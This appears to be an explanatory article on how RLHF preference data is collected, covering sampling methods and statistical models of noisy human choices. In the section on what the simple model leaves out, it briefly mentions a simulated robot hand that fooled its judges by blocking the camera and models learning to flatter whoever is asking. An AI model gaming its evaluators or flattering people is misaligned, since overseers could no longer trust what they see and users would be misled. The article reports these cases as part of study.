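# Collecting preference feedback from a base model: how completions are sampled and how noisy human judgement is modelled

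## What is collected, and how is this step usually written down?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgements of their output. A developer shows a person several answers a model has generated to the same question and asks which is best. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network to score any answer, then trains the language model to give answers that score well. The later stages get all their information about human wishes from these choices, so much depends on which answers people saw and how reliably they judged them.

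RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a regularly updated textbook, now treats it as one part of "post-training", the work that follows a model's first training on bulk text. Developers also fine-tune models on worked examples and train them on tasks whose answers a program can check, but they still collect preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid crowd workers do for the company. According to Lambert, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the methods of collection, so much of the public knowledge of this step still rests on a few older papers.

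### What goes into a comparison

A *prompt* is the text that a user gives the model, and a *completion* is one full answer to it. The model builds a completion out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one and appends it. The probability of a whole completion is the product of these steps. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it with $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the completion $y$:

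$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the *policy*, the model treated as a probability distribution over completions given a prompt. Because the software samples completions at random, a developer can get several different candidates from a single model using the same prompt.

The candidates that a person judges together form a *comparison batch*, which commonly contains two completions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four completions and asked for the best. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank between four and nine. A ranking of $K$ completions contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each ranking gave them between 6 and 36. Comparisons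 from the same batch are not independent. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the network overfitted after a single pass, so they had to keep each batch together in training.

The recorded answer is the *preference label*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. When asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but a developer can't tell from the label whether the name or the cautious advice decided the matter. Lambert points out that the chosen completion is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all of them may be wrong. Some interfaces ask for more detail,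 such as a position on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

Researchers assume that the labels reflect a *reward*, an unobserved number that measures how good the person finds a completion. The *reward model* is the network that estimates this number from the labels. It is used mainly because people are slow to judge completions. Ouyang and colleagues fitted theirs to rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score the completions instead.

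An invented example will help with what follows. The prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the completions fall into three kinds.

| Completion | What it is like | Reward | Probability that the model generates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct and clear | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | correct but muddled | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | wrong | 0 | 0.3 |

The average reward is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.8, and training is meant to raise it by moving probability towards A. But the developer never sees the reward column, only the judges' labels, such as "B is better than C". A label can involve A only if the batch contains an A, which has a 19% chance of happening with two independent draws.

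### Which model is the "base model"?

The model that supplies the completions is called the *base model*, a term with more than one meaning. It usually means a model that has only been through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties.

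A developer would learn little from comparing two rambles of that sort, so most developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) defines the base model as whatever model preference training starts from. This definition covers models with and without such fine-tuning, which fits practice. Most of the comparisons in the InstructGPT work came from models trained on demonstrations, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. For their writing-style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also fine-tuned their model first, but on a corpus of books rather than demonstrations.

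In the sky example, fine-tuning on demonstrations would change the last column but not the rewards. A model with more such training might produce A with probability 0.4 and C almost never, so the judges would compare different pairs even though their preferences were the same.

### Why people compare and do not score

The modern procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which collected comparisons from people, although asking them for the reward directly looks simpler. The researchers were training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equal or declare them impossible to compare. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped the incomparable pairs. Contractors took three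 to five seconds per answer on average. Learning from comparisons was not new, as the paper acknowledges, but Christiano and colleagues applied it at a larger scale. Because the agent was trained on a reward learned from the comparisons, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment.

They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent in them than in absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues found the same with text in early trials. This may be because scoring requires each judge to apply a scale the same way through hours of work, and all judges to apply it alike. Someone who gives completion B a 7 in the morning and a 5 in the afternoon may still rank it above C both times.

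Still, both teams report this from experience and give no figures for it. Christiano and colleagues did test whether a network learned better from comparisons or from scores, but they replaced the human with a program that had access to the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. Neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The experiment therefore supports comparisons as a training signal on some tasks, but it didn't test how consistent people are.

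Another reason to rely on such judgements, according to Lambert, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

A drawback of comparisons is that the label "A is better than B" is the same whether A is slightly better or far better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, think this loses too much information. They prove that no training method that receives only the order of the completions can guarantee picking the model its developer would most prefer, since it cannot weigh a corrected medical error on one prompt against better spelling on two others. The theorem concerns labels without noise. Noisy labels could in principle show the size of a difference, because frequent disagreement suggests a small difference and near-unanimity a large one. The usual logistic formula for choices relies on this. Whitfill and Slocum answer that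 people will agree almost unanimously about both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, and that most datasets contain each pair only once.

Their remedy is to show the two completions side by side and ask how much money the improvement from one to the other would be worth. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, so the amounts are not just noise. However, the test favoured the first model, because only that model had been trained on amounts. The amounts were also hypothetical. Plain comparisons remain the common practice.

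### The two-line model

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the usual description of the collection step into two short expressions:

$$x_i \sim \pi_\theta$$

$$y_i = f(H, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

In the other papers, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a completion, but here $x_i$ is the $i$-th comparison batch and $y_i$ is the feedback on that batch. The prompt has no symbol of its own. The sign $\sim$ means "is a random draw from", and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the base model, so the first expression means "sample some completions from the base model".

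The second expression describes the judging. $H$ is one human, whose desires are assumed to agree with a fixed reward function $r_H$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise for batch $i$. The function $f$ maps the human, the batch and the noise to a label. Casper and colleagues do not specify $f$ or the distribution of the noise. To turn the expression into a statistical model, a researcher has to specify how often noise makes the label contradict a reward difference of a given size.

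Suppose the draw produces the batch {B, C}, and the person's rewards are 1 for B and 0 for C. Without noise, $f$ would always return "B is better than C". With noise, it sometimes returns "C is better than B". Under this model, such a label can only be an error, because the model includes only one person's preferences.

Kang writes the same step as three random draws. A prompt is drawn from a distribution of prompts, then $K$ completions are drawn independently from the base policy, and then the index of the preferred completion is drawn from an unknown "choice law", a set of probabilities that depends on the prompt and the batch. The choice law contains the randomness that $\epsilon$ supplies in the shorter version. For example, if a person picks B over C with probability 0.7, the shorter version can express this by letting $\epsilon$ be a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and having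 $f$ return B whenever $\epsilon$ is below 0.7. Kang's version has the advantage of making explicit that somebody chose the prompts and that the completions in a batch are separate draws from one policy.

### What the two lines leave out

Casper and colleagues do not believe their own formula. They call it misspecified, a statistician's word for a model that no choice of parameters can make true of the data, and in an appendix they replace it. In slightly lighter notation, the new version is:

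$$H_{\text{sample}}, H_{\text{judge}} \sim \Delta H$$

$$x_i \sim s(\pi_\theta, H_{\text{sample}}, c_{\text{sample}})$$

$$y_i = f(v(\pi_\theta, x_i), H_{\text{judge}}, c_{\text{judge}})$$

Here $\Delta H$, a distribution over people or groups of people, replaces the single human. One person drawn from it helps produce the batch, and one judges it. These may be the same person, as when a worker chats with a model and rates its replies, or different people. For InstructGPT, customers wrote most of the prompts and contractors judged the answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who only reads a prompt may mistake what its writer wanted. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by John Schulman, of whether different people should fill the two roles so that models do not learn to flatter whoever is asking.

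The new version also drops the fixed reward function. Casper and colleagues deny that such a function can represent a person's values, and the new version doesn't require that it can. This is the most awkward change, because the reward model was meant to approximate $r_H$ and the appendix gives no other target.

The terms $c_{\text{sample}}$ and $c_{\text{judge}}$ stand for context, and they drop the assumption that a person always judges the same way. Context includes the instructions given to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same labeller could therefore correctly give opposite labels to the same pair. Context would also include fatigue and the examples the labeller had just seen.

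The rendering function $v$ maps the batch to what the person sees. In the two-line model, the judge sees the whole example. Casper and colleagues recall an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen this looked the same as reaching for it. A rendering can also add information, such as the output of tools that inspect the model's inner workings.

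Last, the sampling process $s$ replaces the plain draw from the base model. It can take all its completions from elsewhere, as with the PRISM pair, whose two answers came from two different models. It can also involve a person, who steers the model towards certain completions by chatting freely with it. A malicious worker could use that freedom to plant bad examples. In longer conversations, the labels also affect later sampling, because the chat by convention continues from the reply the person chose.

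The new version drops the noise term $\epsilon$ without explanation. On the natural reading, the same person in the same context with the same display now always gives the same label, and what looked like chance before is a difference between people or occasions. A win for C over B is therefore no longer automatically an error. It might come from a judge who likes short answers, or from the last hour of a shift. But a developer can use this description only with a record of who judged what, and in which circumstances. If the dataset contains only batches and labels, the analyst can't separate these differences and has to put $\epsilon$ back in to cover them all. That may be why, in 2026, Liu and colleagues, like Kang, still start from the simpler assumption of a single reward function for everybody.

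## How are the candidate completions sampled?

In the two-line model, the batch is a random draw from the base model. In practice, a developer has to decide which model to sample from, how random the sampling should be, and how many completions to show at once. These decisions determine which differences people judge, and so what the reward model can learn.

### Temperature and top-p

For every token that could come next, the network computes a number called a *logit*. The software turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

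$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is a positive number called the *temperature*. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the probabilities that the model learned in training. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, which makes the likely tokens even more likely. Near zero the software always picks the most likely token, so every completion of a prompt is the same. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

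Dividing the logits by $T$ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model explaining why the sky is blue has written "because air molecules", and there are only four possible next tokens.

| Next token | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scatter | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| reflect | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
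| absorb | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| paint | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2, so 0.50 becomes 0.25. The four squares sum to 0.365, and 0.25 / 0.365 is 0.68.

The last column shows *nucleus sampling*, also called *top-p sampling*. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list whose total reaches $p$, and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1. Here the top two tokens total 0.80 and the top three 0.95, so a cut-off of 0.9 keeps three and drops "paint". This is useful because a real vocabulary is huge (50,257 tokens for the model that Ziegler and colleagues used) and the probabilities of the unlikely tokens add up. If senseless tokens had a combined probability of 1% at every step, 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one. Top-p sampling removes most of these tokens but keeps the likely ones in proportion to one another.

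One token can decide what kind of answer follows. After "scatter" the model will probably give the correct explanation, and after "reflect" it may well give the old, mistaken one that the sky reflects the sea. A choice between "scatter" and "disperse" would change only the wording. Temperature affects both kinds of choice in the same way.

Ziegler and colleagues made the temperature part of the policy. They divided the initial model's logits by 0.7 for the style tasks and for summaries of Reddit posts, and by 0.5 for summaries of news articles, and treated the result as the model to be trained. They also resampled each continuation until it had a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, then cut the text there so that labellers would see something like a finished sentence. The labellers therefore judged samples from a narrower distribution than the raw model's.

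### What two or four draws contain

In the sky example, the model generates the clear answer A with probability 0.1, the muddled answer B with 0.6 and the wrong answer C with 0.3. The chance that $n$ independent draws include at least one A is $1 - 0.9^n$. This is 19% for two draws and 34% for four, and it first exceeds 90% at 22 draws.

The two completions in a pair are of the same kind with probability $0.1^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.46$. Completions of the same kind have equal rewards, so under the two-line model the label depends only on noise. The other pairs are B against C (36%), A against B (12%) and A against C (6%). The reward model's training data would therefore contain plenty of evidence that correct answers beat wrong ones, but much less that clear answers beat muddled ones.

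Lowering the temperature would make this worse. Suppose, as a simplification, that $T = 0.5$ acted on the three kinds of answer as it does on tokens. Squaring their probabilities and rescaling gives A about 2%, B 78% and C 20%. Only 4% of pairs would then contain an A, and 65% would be of a single kind. A becomes rarer even though it is the best answer, because lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the answers that are already most probable.

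Larger batches of completions help, and they also save labour. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four completions per prompt, partly so that each person had to read and understand the prompt only once.

### Where the best-documented projects got their completions

Ziegler and colleagues sampled completions from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In some runs, all the completions came from the initial model. In others, which the team called *online*, new completions came from the policy as it changed during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. They worried that training would move the policy towards text unlike the text that people had judged, and that the reward model would then have to score this unfamiliar text.

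The effect of online collection depended on the task. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline versions did equally well on the style tasks. With 60,000 labels each on news summaries, labellers preferred the online version's summary for 65% of articles. Chance may explain part of that gap, since training runs varied a good deal and repeating them with human labels was expensive. Online collection was also hard to run, because some of a careless labeller's answers might be used to train the reward model before quality checks caught that person. As a compromise, the team recommended collecting a large batch, training on it, then sampling the next batch from the new policy.

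*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this batch approach. Labellers saw two summaries of a Reddit post, chose the better one and marked how confident they were. The sources of summaries included Reddit users, models fine-tuned on those users' summaries, and models trained with reinforcement learning. They also included *best-of-N sampling*, in which the software generates $N$ summaries at temperature 0.7, scores them with a reward model and keeps the top one. $N$ ranged from 8 to 512. In the sky example, best-of-8 with a perfect reward model would produce A 57% of the time instead of 10%, with no further training of the policy.

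The team admit that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time. Based on the counts in their appendix, about 44% of the comparisons behind the final reward model included a summary by a Reddit user. This is partly because most batches included some comparisons between these summaries and a fixed model's, to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting. Only about two fifths of the comparisons were between two samples from a single policy, the case the two-line model describes. People agreed least when comparing two high-temperature samples from one policy after reinforcement learning. The team sampled at temperature zero for their final evaluations because the summaries were better, but that setting would be useless for collecting comparisons from a single model, since both summaries would be the same.

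*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes the interface Anthropic built for its early assistant (Bai and colleagues, 2022). A labeller chatted with the model, received two possible replies, and marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has no midpoint.

| Project | Source of the completions | Shown together | Answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|
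| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2; in online runs also the policy in training | 4 | the best one |
| Stiennon and colleagues | fine-tuned models, models after reinforcement learning, best-of-N, Reddit users | 2 | the better one, with a degree of confidence |
| Ouyang and colleagues | mostly models fine-tuned on demonstrations, some after reinforcement learning | 4 to 9 | a ranking |
| Bai and colleagues | the assistant, in conversation with the labeller | 2 | a position on an eight-point scale |

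Most developers now assume that the completions should be *on-policy*, meaning sampled from the model in training. Lambert notes that they use the term loosely, for data from the same family of models and not necessarily from the latest version. The argument is much the same as in 2019. Each model has its own patterns of phrasing, so labels on text from a closely related model are more reliable for the kinds of output that training will affect most. Lambert cites research in which on-policy data worked better than popular datasets that pool completions from many models, but says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. He finds it consistent with the public reports on early Claude models and Llama 2, both of which went through several rounds of RLHF. Meta collected the Llama 2 data in 14 stages.

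Staying on-policy also ties collection to a timetable. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the developer hopes the labels will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. If they don't, people spend the last weeks judging completions from a model its developers don't trust.

### What contractors and users see in 2026

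Lambert reports that the largest recent public datasets of human preferences come from Nvidia's HelpSteer project, and that the balance between human and AI labels used for the latest models is unknown. Much of what is known about commercial developers comes from their interfaces and from journalists.

Some comparisons now come from ordinary users. Lambert describes ChatGPT showing him two replies from different test versions and asking which he preferred. The replies were very close in content, like the same-kind pairs in the sky example. A company may train on such choices or use them only to decide which version is better.

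Paid workers also see real conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a September 2026 article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and summarises what they believe the user wants. They then rate and critique a set of responses that ChatGPT has generated. One instruction guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Other documents tell contractors to discourage flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human.

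The added summary records how the contractor understood the prompt, a step where Ouyang and colleagues had feared mistakes. The dashboard also shows the contractor something different from what the user saw. It hides the username and sometimes adds an overview of the user's earlier use of ChatGPT, which can include where they live. OpenAI first filters the text for personal information, and says the filter can remove too much or too little. In the notation of Casper and colleagues, all of this belongs to the rendering function $v$.

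Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. A contractor for the platform Outlier told Nieman Lab that she does similar work, reading real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT and rating the responses by a rubric. If a user asked for a cover letter, she checks whether the letter uses the experience that the job description calls for, is grammatical, and has the right tone.

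A developer can turn ratings like these into comparisons afterwards. UltraFeedback, for example, paired the highest-rated completion for each prompt with a random lower-rated one.

### When four samples share one outlook

When someone tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss," they might want a reply that draws on their faith, or they might prefer a secular one. If the model almost never generates the religious reply, no comparison will contain it, and no number of labels will show that anybody wanted it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), mostly by researchers at Meta, tested how often this happens. It is the most thorough study of how the choice of samples limits what preference data can show.

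The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples chosen to represent each country. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and showed each person 20 of them, with four responses to each. One was a default response from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prepared the other three so that two stood at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. They analysed two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel identified as the main ones along which answers to the World Values Survey vary, though these do not cover every difference in values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, with 0 for one end, 0.5 for the balanced response and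 1 for the other end.

In every country, most people's scores lay near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Some of this spread is probably noise. About 70% of the prompts dealt with the two dimensions, so a person's two scores rest on roughly 14 choices in total. With so few choices, even people with identical preferences would have received somewhat different scores.

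The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models at temperature 1, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. It classified 80–91% of the prepared responses correctly, depending on the language and the dimension. In English, the answers from all 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive sides. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned towards the opposite sides.

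For preference data, the contents of a batch are a more telling test. The researchers drew batches of four answers to a prompt from one model and counted how often at least one answer expressed a given value. Averaged over the models, 15% of batches contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. If all prompts were alike, 15% would mean that a single draw gives a traditional answer about 4% of the time.

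The team also tried temperatures of 0 and 0.5, but coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. Choosing tokens more randomly can change a sentence's wording without changing its outlook, as with "scatter" and "disperse". The team did not test temperatures above 1.

Their remedy was to stop drawing the answers independently. They gave one model the prompt with an added instruction that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model then generates all four in a single run, with each answer depending on those before it:

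$$q(y_1, \dots, y_4 \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{4} \pi(y_k \mid \tilde{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt together with the instruction. Zhang and colleagues call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because once a batch contains one type of answer, another of that type becomes less likely. Average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction names neither. If each independent draw had a 4% chance of giving a particular type of answer, a developer would need 23 answers per prompt to reach 60%.

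The next experiment tested whether the better coverage changes what a model can learn. It used the prompts from PRISM, whose original answers were sampled from 21 models, also at temperature 1. The researchers compared three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the original PRISM answers, and negatively correlated answers from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o labelled each set in the role of a person who always preferred one particular value. The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models towards that value with four methods, ranging from putting examples in the prompt to reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4o compare the steered models with the originals.

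With independent samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals at close to chance rates, even when 21 models were used instead of one. With negatively correlated samples, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. They also rose for secular and self-expressive values, which the models already favour. This makes sense because a preference for secular answers can show up in the labels only if the batch contains a less secular answer to reject.

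This last experiment used no human preferences. The judge chose the winners in the training data and also graded the trained models. On a hand-labelled test, it was right only 86% of the time for the first dimension and 78% for the second. The researchers argue that the comparison is still fair because the same judge labelled all three sets and only the candidates differed. The experiment is good evidence that the candidates can prevent a preference from being learned at all, but weaker evidence about how much real labellers would gain, since they have mixed preferences and don't judge by a single value.

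Generating answers under a special instruction is also in tension with on-policy sampling, because the answers are not draws from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ and Kang's assumption of independent draws from one policy no longer holds. As a compromise, the first batch of each conversation in the researchers' own public dataset, Community Alignment, combines three deliberately different answers with one default answer from Llama. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same batch, so the data can be used to measure how far opinions differ about identical answers.

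### Why later models give less varied samples

The experiments at Meta used Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Newer models seem to give more similar answers when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected at least 30 answers to each of 279 open-ended prompts from 15 open models, with one release per year from 2024 to 2026 in each of five families. It sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 and measured 25 features of the answers, from meaning and vocabulary to the use of lists. Between 2024 and 2026, 22 of the features changed significantly, and on 17 of those a model's answers to the same prompt became more alike. The models also differ in size and architecture, so the study can't show what caused the trend.

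Drawing each batch from several models may give people plenty to choose between in style but little in substance. The same study found that models had grown less alike on 14 of the 21 features where the difference between them changed, but the differences grew most in features such as how answers close and how varied their vocabulary is. In overall meaning, the models' answers had become more alike. This is consistent with the failure of the 21 PRISM models to supply enough variety of values.

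Reinforcement learning is one likely cause of the repetition. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to answer questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. A program computed the reward by scoring the answer and each supporting citation. The researchers used GRPO, which generates several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Before and after training, they drew 30 answers per question at temperature 0.7 and counted two answers as distinct if their scores differed in any component. The average number of distinct answers fell from 4.04 to 1.33. Among groups of three answers, the share with any difference fell from 45% to 11%.

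Most of the lost variety consisted of bad answers. The average number of distinct answers that earned at least half of the possible score rose slightly, from 0.88 to 1.09. This is an improvement for a user but a problem for someone collecting comparisons, because a pair with equal rewards gives no information about the reward, however good both answers are. A program assigned these rewards, not people, so the figures show how strong the effect can be but don't measure it for preference training.

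The sky example shows how the loss can happen. Most of its informative pairs compare B with C, so training on the labels will mainly teach the model to avoid C. Suppose the model ends up generating A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. In the next round, every pair that differs compares A with B, the one distinction the model has yet to learn, and such pairs rise from 12% to 18% of the total. But in the other 82%, up from 46%, both completions are of the same kind, so the developer pays for more labels that carry no information.

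Raising the temperature recovers only part of the variety. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.5, the score of the best of 30 answers from a model trained with GRPO rose from 0.767 to 0.788. This score tends to be higher when the answers differ in useful ways. A model trained with their own method scored 0.847 at the lower temperature. Their method has the model write three answers in one run and rewards the set for its best answer under each of many weightings of the score's components, which encourages the answers to specialise. The model trained this way gave an average of 3.33 distinct answers out of 30, of which 2.44 earned at least half of the possible score.

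In the same experiments, the researchers simply instructed untrained models to give three different answers at once. The variety of scores rose on the question-answering task but fell sharply on a maze-routing task, probably because the small model could rarely write three valid routes at once and every invalid route scored zero. Negatively correlated sampling therefore depends on a model that can write several competent answers on request, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama evidently could for everyday questions.

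## How does the standard model turn a reward into a noisy choice?

The two-line model doesn't specify how a person's reward and random noise combine into a label. Most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one completion to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their rewards.

### A reward plus an error

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted a single law for comparing both physical intensities and qualities with no physical unit, such as the excellence of specimens on an educational scale or opinions on disputed public issues. In his account, an object makes a slightly different impression each time a person judges it, and the person reports whichever object impresses them more at that moment.

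Applied to completions, this means that the person does not act on the reward $r_A$ itself but on $r_A + \varepsilon_A$, where $\varepsilon_A$ is a random error. The error might come from a misread sentence or a passing irritation with bullet points. The person picks A over B if

$$r_A + \varepsilon_A > r_B + \varepsilon_B$$

so the probability of picking A is the probability that $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $r_A - r_B$. Economists call this *random utility*. To get a number out of it, a researcher has to choose a distribution for the errors.

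Thurstone chose the Gaussian bell curve. The difference between two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, which gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two errors.

The standard model uses independent *Gumbel* errors instead, as Zeng and colleagues explain. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and the probability of an error below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $\Delta$ for $r_A - r_B$. If A's error happens to be $t$, A wins whenever B's error is below $t + \Delta$. Averaging over every possible $t$ gives

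$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t} e^{-e^{-t}} \, e^{-e^{-(t+\Delta)}} \, dt = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-v(1+e^{-\Delta})} \, dv = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where the second step substitutes $v = e^{-t}$. The result is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma(\Delta)$.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 in a different form. They gave each item a positive strength $w$ and set

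$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}$$

which is the same thing if $w = e^{r}$. In the sky example, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 become strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The clear answer A therefore beats the muddled answer B with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. B beats the wrong answer C with the same probability, because the difference is again 1. A beats C with probability 0.88.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) reviews such derivations. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward to the Elo rating in chess, where a difference in points likewise predicts who will win. On the Elo scale, A would lead B by about 174 points.

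The formula predicts that any two of the three percentages determine the third, which can be tested against data. The odds are 2.72 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so they must be 2.72 × 2.72, or about 7.39 to 1, for A over C.

### The "Boltzmann-rational" person

Researchers who teach robots from human behaviour usually write the formula with one more symbol. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the probability of choosing an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ as

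$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

A chooser who follows this formula is called *Boltzmann-rational*, after the Boltzmann distribution in physics. The number $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*, and its inverse is the noise scale. With two options, the formula reduces to $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$.

| $\beta$ | A beats B | A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
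| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random. In the limit of infinite $\beta$, the person always picks the better option, and a label preferring A to B becomes the hard constraint $r_A \geq r_B$. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such a constraint cuts the space of possible weights in half.

Jeon and colleagues like the formula because it covers much more than comparisons. For example, they treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on, and so as evidence that carrying on had the lower reward. They also derive the formula by assuming that people accept options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, rather than by assuming errors of perception. Of the choice probabilities that satisfy this condition, the Boltzmann formula gives those with the highest entropy, which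 roughly means that it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses. A wider margin gives a smaller $\beta$.

Zeng and colleagues describe another route to the same formula, in which the person balances reward against a penalty for departing from a default way of choosing, perhaps because careful thought takes effort. The formula follows if the default is to pick at random and the penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. We cannot tell from preference labels which of these accounts is right, since they all lead to the same probabilities.

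### Slips on easy comparisons

Under the logistic curve, errors die out as the difference grows. At a difference of 10, a person should pick the worse completion about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people click the wrong button or stop paying attention more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a *lapse rate* of 10%, meaning that one answer in ten was random whatever the clips showed. With $\lambda$ for the lapse rate, the formula becomes

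$$P(A \succ B) = (1 - \lambda)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

| Model | A beats B (difference 1) | A beats C (difference 2) | Difference of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Gaussian with the same overall spread | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.9995 |
| Logistic with a 10% lapse rate | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.948 |

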